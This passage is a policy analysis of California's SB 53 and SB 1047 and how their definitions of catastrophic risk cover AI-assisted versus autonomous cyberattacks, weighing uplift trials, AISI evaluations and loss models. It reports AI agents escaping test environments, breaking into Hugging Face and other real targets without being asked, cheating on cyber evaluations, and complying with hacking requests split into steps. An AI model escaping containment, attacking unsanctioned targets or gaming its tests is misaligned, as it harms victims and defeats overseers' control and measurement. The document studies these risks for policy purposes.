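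SB 1047 had its own gap for testing. Its ban on using a dangerous model and its duty to assess a model before use did not apply while the developer used the model only for training or reasonable evaluation. But other duties started before training, including having a safety protocol, being able to shut the model down and taking reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks. Those duties would still have applied if the developer's agent escaped from a test.

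How an agent gets out of its test environment affects only one of SB 53's two routes, the one that covers evading control. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the service that connected their test environment to the internet. Anthropic's models reached the internet because their environment was misconfigured, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the breach. An agent that gets out through its developer's mistake may not have evaded control. But if it then breaks into someone else's systems, it has carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, so a large enough loss would count either way.

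OpenAI's proposed amendment would remove the minimum loss for part of this case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the new duty would apply to models still in training or evaluation, so it would affect only one of the six attacks, the test escape.

### The flaws behind the port attack

In the port attack, a foreign intelligence service uses a model to search the software that runs the terminals. The model finds several unknown flaws, and the service's own hackers use them to carry out the attack. Models can already find such flaws. The California State Assembly paper describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and infrastructure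 organisations so they could repair critical software.

The enacted law does not cover the port attack, because the model only searched software for flaws, which is not a cyberattack, and people carried out the attack itself. This is true even if the model searched for a week with nobody watching. The law would cover the search only if it turned into an attack, for instance if the model tested a flaw by breaking into a working port.

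SB 1047 is harder to apply. A bare description of a flaw probably does not count as "precise instructions". The crimes clause might cover an agent that searched for the flaw on its own on behalf of an attacker whose purpose was clear, again as a form of aiding and abetting. The catch-all fits better here than for the worm, since closing the ports is plainly a harm to public security. But the objection that this reading would make the words "precise instructions" pointless applies here too.

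If the model also explained how to use the flaws against the terminals, SB 1047's cyberattack clause would very likely apply, but the enacted law would still not cover the attack.

Under every version, the developer can also dispute causation, because a state with skilled hackers and plenty of time might have found other flaws without the model. That argument is stronger here than in the worm attack, where the person could not have written the program alone.

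As enacted, SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" but not that of foreign governments. If a US agency lawfully let an agent attack a foreign port without supervision, the resulting loss would not count. The July text had no such exclusion. SB 1047 instead exempted products and services where its requirements would strictly conflict with the terms of a federal contract.

### When hackers release a poison

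SB 53's weapons clause might cover one kind of human-directed attack that its cyberattack clause leaves out. Suppose hackers use a model's expert guidance to take over the controls of a chemical plant, open the valves on its chlorine tanks and kill 80 people nearby. The cyberattack clause does not apply, because people directed the attack. But the model may have provided "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a chemical weapon, and the weapons clause does not require that the model act without human oversight.

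SB 53 does not define a chemical weapon. In ordinary speech, the term suggests something like a shell filled with nerve gas, not a tank of chlorine for treating water. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, uses a broader definition. It counts toxic chemicals as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, so chlorine that an attacker releases to poison people can qualify. The definition of weapons of mass destruction in California's Penal Code also covers industrial agents intentionally released as weapons, but it lists these separately from chemical warfare agents, so a developer could argue that the two are different.

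The word "release" supports the broad reading, because opening the valves is the release. The legislative history counts against it, because lawmakers removed help with cyberattacks from the bill in September 2025, and a court might doubt that they left some of it in the weapons clause. The argument seems reasonable if the attack was meant to poison people, but it is weak if the hackers only wanted to stop production and the leak was an accident.

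Even on the broad reading, the clause would cover few attacks. It would not apply if the hackers blew up the plant and the blast killed the victims, because the chemicals would not have acted as a poison. Nor would it apply to opening a dam or crashing trains. A hack that made a nuclear plant release radiation would raise the same question about radiological weapons. The model's help would also have to be expert-level, so a simple explanation of how to guess the plant's password would not count.

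SB 1047 could have covered the chlorine attack in two ways. Its weapons clause applied to the "use" of a chemical weapon that caused mass casualties, regardless of the quality of the help. It left the same doubt, though, about what counts as a chemical weapon. Its cyberattack clause applied if the plant was critical infrastructure and the guidance was precise.

### What each law covers alone

SB 53's weapons clause covers some attacks that SB 1047's did not. Suppose terrorists use a model's expert help to build a device that spreads radioactive material over a harbour. Nobody is hurt, but the clean-up and the abandoned buildings cost $5 billion. SB 53's clause covers this attack because it applies to either casualties or property loss. SB 1047's clause required mass casualties, so that bill would have covered the attack only if it fell under the catch-all.

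SB 53 also covers some escapes that SB 1047's more specific clauses would have left out. For example, an agent could escape its developer, copy itself onto a provider's servers and overload them, causing a $2 billion outage without attacking anyone. SB 53 covers the loss because the agent evaded control. SB 1047's crimes clause would have applied only if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Ordinary carelessness doesn't meet that standard, so again only the catch-all clause could have covered the loss.

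SB 1047 and SB 53 each exclude some publicly available information that the other does not. Under SB 1047, a developer could point to a smaller AI model that gave an ordinary person the same information, because the bill ruled out only the large models it regulated as alternative sources. SB 53 rules out all foundation models, whatever their size. If a small free chatbot gives the same instructions for making a nerve agent as a frontier model, SB 1047 might have excluded the harm, but SB 53 does not. SB 53 does exclude information in an obscure technical archive if it is publicly accessible, while SB 1047 excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably find it.

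SB 1047 generally required a training cost above $100 million in addition to 10^26 operations, while SB 53 requires only the operations. As computing gets cheaper, a model could meet SB 53's test but not SB 1047's. SB 53's enacted definition of catastrophic risk is also wider than the July text's in one respect. The committee's amendments would have limited it to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, but the enacted definition applies to every frontier developer, though the heavier duties still depend on revenue.

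Conversely, SB 1047 covered many crimes that SB 53 does not mention. An agent that sabotages a pipeline by setting a fire commits arson, which is in the Penal Code but is not one of the crimes SB 53 lists (murder, assault, extortion and theft). If the agent starts the fire by hacking the pipeline's controls unsupervised, SB 53 covers it as a cyberattack. If it uses a robot instead, SB 53 covers the property loss only if the agent also evaded someone's control.

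SB 1047 also covers more attacks because its threshold is lower. If each of the six attacks had cost $700 million, neither version of SB 53 would have covered any of them, even the two where nobody supervised the agent. SB 1047 would still have covered the blackout, the ransom attack, the unattended agent and the test escape.

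## Evidence on AI-assisted attackers and on AI acting alone

No published work seems to estimate the chance that either AI-assisted attackers or AI acting alone will produce an attack costing more than $1 billion. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the most likely source is a mixture of the two, in which a person wants to cause the damage and an AI agent does most of the work. People were behind the past attacks that cost billions, and no known attack that an AI agent started by itself has come close to that cost. But agents can now carry out long attacks on poorly defended test networks almost unaided, so human attackers have less and less to do themselves.

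A trial that gives some people AI and others none measures uplift. A test in which a model attacks a simulated network on its own measures ability, but it can't show whether attackers would use that ability or whether a model would attack without being told to. Threat reports describe real attackers, but only those who were detected. Loss models use such evidence to estimate the financial damage, and they depend heavily on expert guesses.

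### People working with and without AI

The best evidence on how much AI helps human hackers is a randomised trial that Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026). They ran it at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking exercises, each representing a complete attack. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

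On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For people with a technical background, the gap was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

This result is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. The researchers split 157 people by skill and by access to AI, which left each group so small that even a real gain of 18 points could be hard to tell from luck. And if nearly everyone fails a task, the completion rate cannot show whether AI brought some of them closer to success. The trial does show that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable beginners to finish a difficult attack in the time allowed.

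Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in a chain. The researchers think it gave them basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than a steady advantage throughout. Help of this kind would probably increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it would increase the size of the largest attack.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with their safeguards on, and someone using a model without safeguards might gain more. Safeguards do not stop everything, though. *Script Kiddie Uplift* tested ten models on eight simple hacking tasks and reports that they rarely refused when the requests came one step at a time, even though the same models recognised the safety concerns when researchers asked about them separately. In a study with 38 novices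 and 101 attempts, those who had AI help with code got nearly one step further on average.

Results from a hacking competition suggest that skilled people gain the most from AI agents. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams across 36 challenges over three days. According to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became considerably more productive, while less skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The company also sells training to the kind of teams it studied.

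The competition and the trial do not necessarily conflict. RAND's participants asked chatbots questions, and chatbots can teach a beginner the basics. The competition teams used agents, and a beginner may not notice when an agent has gone wrong. If experienced people do gain more from agents, that matters for the largest attacks, because ransomware gangs and state hackers already know how to break into a big organisation. A law that covers only help to novices would miss what the model adds to their work.

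No trial has tested those attackers directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that researchers cannot run a realistic experiment in which a top state team attacks espionage targets with and without AI.

Trials of attackers also don't measure how AI helps defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025), 58 people looked for fraudulent emails or signs of an intrusion. They raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions when they worked with a language model. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, uplift in a trial may not lead to larger losses. However, the study tested whether people could recognize threats, not whether they could stop an attack in progress.

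Aguirre and colleagues recommended that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models might provide. SB 53 requires something close to this for weapons but not for cyberattacks.

### Agents without a skilled operator

RAND repeated its exercises a few months later without the participants. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the exercises to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands on a computer, running on two models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

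The trial participants had up to eight hours and chatbots from August 2025, but almost none of them solved the harder challenges. On those challenges, moving from a 2025 chatbot to a 2026 agent made far more difference than moving from no AI to a chatbot. An estimate of uplift can therefore go out of date before it is published.

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. That inference is reasonable, but they ran the agent themselves and no novices took part. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had left on the target. The researchers saw this as a warning about victims who only partly repair their systems, but it also means that at least one run began with some of the work already done.

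AISI has built harder tests. In "The Last Ones", an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack that reaches industrial equipment. AISI published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April 2026 and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May.

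| Model | Report | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 of 32 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts, 22 steps on average | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Not given |

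No model had finished either simulation before April. Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to finish. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed the 32-step attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

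To measure the speed of progress, AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

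The estimate changes little when any single model is left out, with doubling times ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. However, the estimate depends on a few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of all the tasks.

AISI also limits the computing power a model can use on each task, which lowers the scores. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a length. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. The measure is therefore near its ceiling and cannot show how models would do on an operation that takes a team of hackers months.

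In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open-weight models' safeguards barely slowed the testers down. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

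### What the simulations leave out

AISI's simulated attacks begin after the agent already has access to the network. Nobody defends the network, it lacks the security tools that many companies run, and the tests don't penalize the agent for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

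These gaps matter especially for billion-dollar losses. A company big enough to lose that much usually employs people to watch for intruders, and they may stop an attack after a few of its 32 steps. Sperisen and colleagues also want tests with active defenders, but these cost much more and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI plans to add defences to its simulations.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent, so it improved less at avoiding defences than at finding and exploiting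 flaws.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the same model in stronger terms, stating that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The two accounts are compatible if "well-protected" means less than "fully hardened". A billion-dollar attack requires only a target that is valuable enough and has a weakness the agent can find, and that target need not be the best defended.

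The tests may also overstate models' skill. AISI's *Blog* reported that, by July 2026, its researchers had found cheating in all of their cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by exploiting the test itself has not necessarily shown that it could attack a company.

### What attackers and agents have chosen to do

In AISI's tests, the researchers told the model to attack and gave it network access. The results therefore show what an agent could do for a malicious user, but not how many malicious users would hand an attack over to an agent.

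Threat reports are the main evidence on how attackers use AI. Murray and colleagues summarised uses that range from unskilled criminals writing more convincing fraudulent emails to state hackers developing more advanced malicious software. They also drew on Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who used data from Google's threat intelligence staff and Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, to sort real attempts to use AI into seven types, such as phishing, malicious software and the use of previously unknown flaws. Murray and colleagues found this list too narrow for modelling whole attacks, because a type like phishing is only one step in an attack.

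Most of this is AI help to human attackers. Cases in which an agent did nearly everything are newer and rarer. They include the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people still approved the important steps. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* also mentions a ransomware operation that Sysdig, another security company, documented in July 2026 and called the first fully autonomous one. That label describes how the operation ran, but it doesn't establish whether a person picked the victim or watched the agent, which is what would matter under SB 53.

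Threat reports probably undercount both AI-assisted attacks and attacks by AI acting alone. An AI company can see what its own customers do, but not what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Security companies see the attacks their customers suffer, but a victim often can't tell from the damage whether the attacker used AI. The reports therefore can't give a reliable ratio of the two kinds of attack.

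Agents sometimes attack when nobody has asked them to, as the breach of Hugging Face showed. AISI had a smaller incident in 2026 while comparing two simulated networks. Across 122 runs with seven models, it found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why one of the models, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on.

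In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This suggests that more capable models are not necessarily better at staying within their instructions, though the comparison covers only OpenAI's models.

In both real incidents, researchers had given the agents a hacking task, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent used for accounting or customer service would attack anyone. Neither incident caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. They do show that an attack can happen without a human deciding on it.

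### From ability to losses

Murray and colleagues built the most detailed published model of how AI help changes losses from cyberattacks. They described nine kinds of attack, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state espionage, and estimated the expected yearly loss from each with and without AI. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

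Suppose 100 gangs each attack ten small firms a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $2 million of damage with each success. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI brings in 50 more gangs and doubles the success rate, the expected loss rises to $300 million. Each successful attack still does $2 million of damage, so none of the new loss would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

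With the models of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage by top state hackers and ransomware against large companies. The largest relative increase was in fraudulent emails. The ransomware scenario is the closest to the attack on Change Healthcare, so at first sight this suggests that AI did not help with the kind of attack that costs billions.

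There are good reasons not to rely on that. Part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the very high losses that raise an average. In the one scenario both groups estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also thought that AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks on large infrastructure. Tests in 2026 have made that view out of date, at least for finding and exploiting flaws.

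The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their model assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard and that defenders do not react, which both raise the estimates. It gives an average loss, but a decision-maker may want the chance of a loss above some amount. The researchers acknowledge that experts find rare extreme losses hard to estimate. Every scenario starts with a human attacker, so the model does not cover attacks by an AI agent acting alone.

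Cybercrime losses are so large that AI could add billions to them without causing a single catastrophe. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, puts the cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion is 0.2 percent of that estimate, far too little to detect within such a wide interval. If it were spread over thousands of frauds, it would not meet any law's definition of a catastrophe.

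A worm could do that much damage in one incident. In July 2026, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated that if frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop tools that could spread a worm through widely used software, the extra damage would plausibly come to billions of dollars a year. Better security has made such worms much harder to build, and GovAI notes that states carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made the worms easier to build, many other attackers would probably try.

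GovAI also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. It asked them how likely it was that at least one worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in losses in 2026 if the ability to develop tools for such attacks were widely available. Of these works, this survey comes closest to giving a probability for SB 53's threshold. But the loss it asked about is ten times that threshold, the answer depends on an assumption that may be false, and GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

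These worms are an example of AI help to human attackers, because a person releases the worm that the model helped to write. The enacted definition therefore leaves out the route to a multibillion-dollar incident that has the most specific published estimate.

Other forecasts are too broad to compare AI-assisted attackers with AI acting alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record in forecasting, gave 70 percent. The event could be of any kind, including a hack, a biological attack or an accident.

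GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of its research, describes a study of the US power grid. A cyberattack of the size the study considers would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded grid cyberattack. This finding does not show that SB 53's $1 billion threshold is out of reach, because a blackout affecting far fewer people could cost that much.

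Insurers do not separate the routes either. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, told Artemis, a news site on insurance investment, that insurers treat AI as strengthening existing attacks, not as a separate risk. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gave a 25 percent chance that insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, would rise 10 points above plan, and a 10 percent chance of a 20-point rise. Either rise could come from one huge attack or many small ones.

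Without a direct estimate, the case that human-directed attacks are the more likely route to extreme damage rests mostly on motive. Gangs and states already want to cause large losses or to profit from them, and AI only has to make them more effective. An agent that attacks on its own has to go outside its instructions, find a valuable target, and then do extreme damage before anyone stops it. In the incidents so far, agents have gone outside their instructions and sometimes found a valuable target.

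On the other hand, accidental attacks could become a serious source of large losses if companies put many more capable agents to work. Hundreds of agents can work at once, as they did at Hugging Face, and they can do a great deal before anyone notices, including damage that nobody intended. There is no record yet from which to estimate how serious these losses could be.

### How the same attack changes category

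AI-assisted attacks and attacks by AI acting alone are also becoming harder to tell apart. In RAND's trial, people with a chatbot decided what to ask, judged the answers and chose what to try next. If a gang attacked a company this way and caused a billion-dollar loss, SB 53 would not cover it, because people directed the attack throughout.

RAND's second test used the same exercises as the first, but the researchers did much less. They gave the agent simple instructions and dealt with stuck processes. Restarting a stuck process is an intervention, but hardly a meaningful one, because it involves no decision about the attack. If the gang worked this way, SB 53 would cover the loss under the broad reading of its oversight condition, but perhaps not under the narrow one.

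If the gang gave the agent its instructions and then left, with no way to stop it, the attack would count under either reading. The gang, the victim and the loss are the same in all three cases. Only the amount of supervision differs, because the gang had less reason to supervise.

Reliability explains much of this. The newer version of Mythos Preview failed to finish AISI's 32-step attack in four of ten attempts. An attacker who watched it and helped when it got stuck might have made some of those attempts succeed, so supervision was worthwhile. As reliability improves, there are fewer failures for a supervisor to fix. Low cost also makes supervision less useful, because an attacker who pays a dollar or two per attempt may find it easier to launch another than to repair a failed one.

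As models improve, SB 53's definition may cover more attacks by people who want them to succeed, without any change in its wording. This would partly make up for the removal of "assist" in September 2025. But it depends on attackers letting AI act alone, and some have reasons to stay involved even with a perfectly reliable agent. A spy may want to approve each step to avoid discovery, and a ransomware gang needs to control what it locks and steals if it wants to be paid.

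A careless criminal has fewer such reasons than a state. Human-directed attacks by the most careful and capable attackers may therefore remain outside the definition longest, and states carried out the recent major worm attacks.

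## Arguments for and against treating cyberattacks differently from weapons

SB 53 covers expert-level help to people who make or release CBRN weapons, but no help to people who carry out cyberattacks. Nobody seems to have defended that exact combination in the public debate of 2025. Trade groups objected to the wording on help with cyberattacks, and supporters defended the bill as a whole. The reasons for the difference therefore come partly from arguments about other matters and partly from the bill's text.

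### Positions on record

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the governor's working group, took no side on any bill. Following an international report on AI safety, it sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. Scams, biased output and privacy violations had already done clear harm. The evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing". Some experts thought severe harm of these kinds was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

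Given this uncertainty, the working group recommended that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning whether foundation models create risks beyond the levels society is used to from older technologies, such as search engines. It framed the question the same way for hacking and biological attacks, so it gave no reason to apply the test more strictly to one than to the other.

The bill's sponsors also treated the two alike. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July 2025, Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, quoted the working group's list of uncertain risks and said SB 53 would help the state "gather more evidence about" them. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that another sponsor, Encode, praised the law's "adaptability and flexible framework" when Newsom signed the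 narrower text. Encode's statement did not mention cyberattacks.

On August 21, 2025, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, sent a letter opposing the bill. BSA (2025) called the clauses on a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack and to "evade" control too broad. Two weeks later, lawmakers removed the wording about assistance but kept the wording about evasion. BSA did not single out expert-level help with weapons for criticism. Earlier that August, the Consumer Technology Association had complained that the whole definition of catastrophic risk was vague and too broad (CTA, 2025).

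Arguing against SB 1047, the trade group Chamber of Progress (2024) dismissed "machines run amok" as a nightmare scenario with no basis in reality and complained that the bill did not address misbehaviour by the people who use models. A year later, SB 53 kept the scenario that the group had dismissed and dropped the one involving misbehaving users.

Groups that wanted stronger rules did not object to the narrower wording either. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists "autonomous cyberattack" among the covered risks without comment. ARI, an advocacy group, argued that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard, but its complaints concerned verification, minimum standards, updating and emergency powers. It illustrated the importance of catastrophic risk by noting that several companies had discovered people using their models for cyberattacks, but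 did not mention that the bill's definition leaves out most attacks of that kind.

### What a model adds to what attackers already have

The argument from marginal risk has four steps:

1. A frontier AI law should count only the risk that models add to what older technology allows.
2. Attackers can already get effective tools, including ransomware and leaked programs for breaking into computers.
3. People who want to make a CBRN weapon can get nothing comparable.
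4. A model's help therefore adds less to cyberattacks than to weapons, and the law can leave it out.

The working group recommended the principle, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made the point about existing tools when they opposed the July draft. Nobody in these exchanges explicitly contrasted cyberattacks with weapons, but the working group's report gives the contrast some support. In it, Bommasani and colleagues called recent progress in biology "especially striking" and cited a finding that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. They also wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown since their March draft, without mentioning hacking in that sentence. However, the same paragraph quotes Google's warning that a later model might cut the cost of major cyberattacks by a factor of ten.

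The weakest step in the argument is the inference that models add little because attackers already have tools. Someone has to use a tool, adapt it and keep going when it fails, and a model can do some of that work. A modest improvement can also do victims more harm when the criminal trade is well developed, because so many people are ready to use it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack from 10 to 15 percent, and that of a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon from 0.1 to 0.5 percent. AI would make the biological attack five times as likely and the cyberattack only one and a half times as likely. But it would add more risk of the cyberattack, 5 percentage points compared with 0.4.

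The working group's test does not specify which comparison to make. Its reference to "levels" of risk suggests comparing total risk, while its search engine example suggests comparing one tool with another, so each side can claim that the test supports its position.

One argument for the difference is that severity matters more than frequency. A pandemic could kill millions of people, while even a very expensive cyberattack usually costs only money. This is a good reason to worry more about biological weapons, but it does not fit SB 53 well, because the law sets the same loss threshold for both. A higher threshold for cyberattacks would have reflected severity better than a rule about who was in charge. Severity also does little to justify treating the least costly weapons cases, such as a contaminated harbour that injures nobody, differently from cyberattacks.

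Those who would count help to human attackers answer the marginal-risk argument by saying that large attacks take skilled people a long time, that such people are scarce, and that models can do part of their work. Committee staff relied on the point about skill when they explained why cyberattacks belonged on the list.

The weakest premise here is that a lack of skill holds attackers back. The gangs and intelligence services most able to cause a billion-dollar loss already employ skilled hackers. They also need access to a valuable target, a way to avoid detection and, if they want money, a way to collect it. RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots found no clear gain for beginners on difficult attacks.

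The argument that AI adds labour is harder to dismiss. A skilled team has only so many hours, and the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign went after about thirty organisations while its members made only a handful of decisions in each operation. A model helps attackers like these more by doing the work than by teaching them how. The weapons clause is therefore an imperfect template for a cyberattack clause. "Expert-level assistance" is a better fit for a model that supplies rare knowledge than for one that does thousands of ordinary tasks quickly, although the second may contribute more to the damage.

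In July 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that models gave attackers much they didn't already have, and RAND's first trial later supported that doubt. Its second test, which used agents from April 2026, did not. The answer to the marginal-risk question changed within a year, but human-directed attacks will remain excluded until the Legislature amends the law.

### Help that defenders need too

Opponents of SB 1047, such as the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would make businesses "more vulnerable" by holding back AI that could protect them from dangerous models developed outside California's control (CalChamber, 2024).

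That argument was about developer liability, but a version of it applies to any clause on assistance. Security staff and attackers ask models many of the same questions, such as whether a program has a flaw and how to exploit it, and a developer often cannot tell which group is asking. If the law covers help to attackers, developers will refuse more of these requests. Defenders will then lose more than attackers, who can lie about their purpose or switch to a model with weaker safeguards.

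The premise that the law would make developers refuse security requests is doubtful. SB 53 does not require a developer to refuse anything. Nobody would have to report a security test that ends with a repaired flaw, because it does not cause a billion-dollar loss. Developers already refuse such requests, as participants in RAND's trial found, even though no legal definition covers them.

Large developers would still face some pressure to refuse requests, because they have to follow their own published frameworks. If a framework promises safeguards once a model becomes good enough at helping hackers, cautious staff may apply them widely, and refusing a request usually takes less work than investigating the person making it.

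Biology has the same overlap, since a vaccine researcher may need information that would also help someone build a weapon. SB 53 addresses this by covering help with the "creation or release" of a weapon. Lawmakers could similarly have covered help with carrying out a cyberattack, but that would work less well because finding an unknown flaw takes the same work whether the person goes on to repair it or use it. Many more people also have a legitimate reason to do that work than in biology. BSA's members, for example, include Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro, which sell security products, and many companies that must protect their own software.

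Developers can also separate attackers from honest users by controlling who gets access to a model's strongest abilities. Anthropic did this when it gave selected companies and infrastructure organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview. A clause on AI help to human attackers would give developers a reason to describe such programmes in their frameworks, and the public could then judge whether the restrictions were harming honest users.

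The overlap between attack and defence is a good reason not to ban models that can help hackers. It is a weaker reason to leave that ability out of a risk assessment, because the assessment can take the benefits to defenders into account.

### Who can be held responsible

Trade groups repeatedly argued that the person who misuses a model should answer for the harm. A defender of SB 53 could turn this into an argument for counting only unsupervised attacks, although nobody on record seems to have put it quite this way:

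1. The criminal law already punishes people who direct cyberattacks, which deters some of them.
2. When an agent attacks unsupervised, there is nobody directing it to punish.
3. Duties on developers should cover the cases that the criminal law cannot.

If the possibility of prosecution were a reason to leave human-directed cyberattacks out of SB 53, it would also be a reason to leave out human-made weapons. Making a nerve agent to kill people is a serious crime, but SB 53 still covers a model's help with it.

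The argument's second premise also fits SB 53 poorly. The law's clause on unsupervised conduct covers a criminal who gives an agent a target and walks away, and the police can arrest that criminal. The argument fits accidents much better. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the researchers had told them to solve test problems, and nobody intended the break-in. A definition based on this reasoning would cover such accidents but exclude every attack that someone intended, making it narrower than the law's definition.

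On the other side, prosecutors cannot reach many attackers. In 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included NotPetya. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the officers are unlikely to stand trial. Ransomware gangs also often work from countries that will not extradite them. But a developer in California has an office, a bank account and employees within the state Attorney General's reach, and it may be able to see the attackers at work.

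The best reply is CalChamber's point that hackers can use models from elsewhere. If Californian companies watch for foreign hackers, the hackers can run a model on their own computers instead. The best freely downloadable models are only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so duties on a few American companies would delay some attackers without stopping them.

That reply is stronger against a law that restricts models than against one that gathers information. If free models follow closed ones by about half a year, an assessment of how much the newest closed model helps hackers also gives early warning of what anyone will soon be able to download. Hospitals and electricity companies could use that time to strengthen their defences. The warning will be shorter if free models catch up faster, but even a short warning is more than the current definition of catastrophic risk provides.

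### Measuring help

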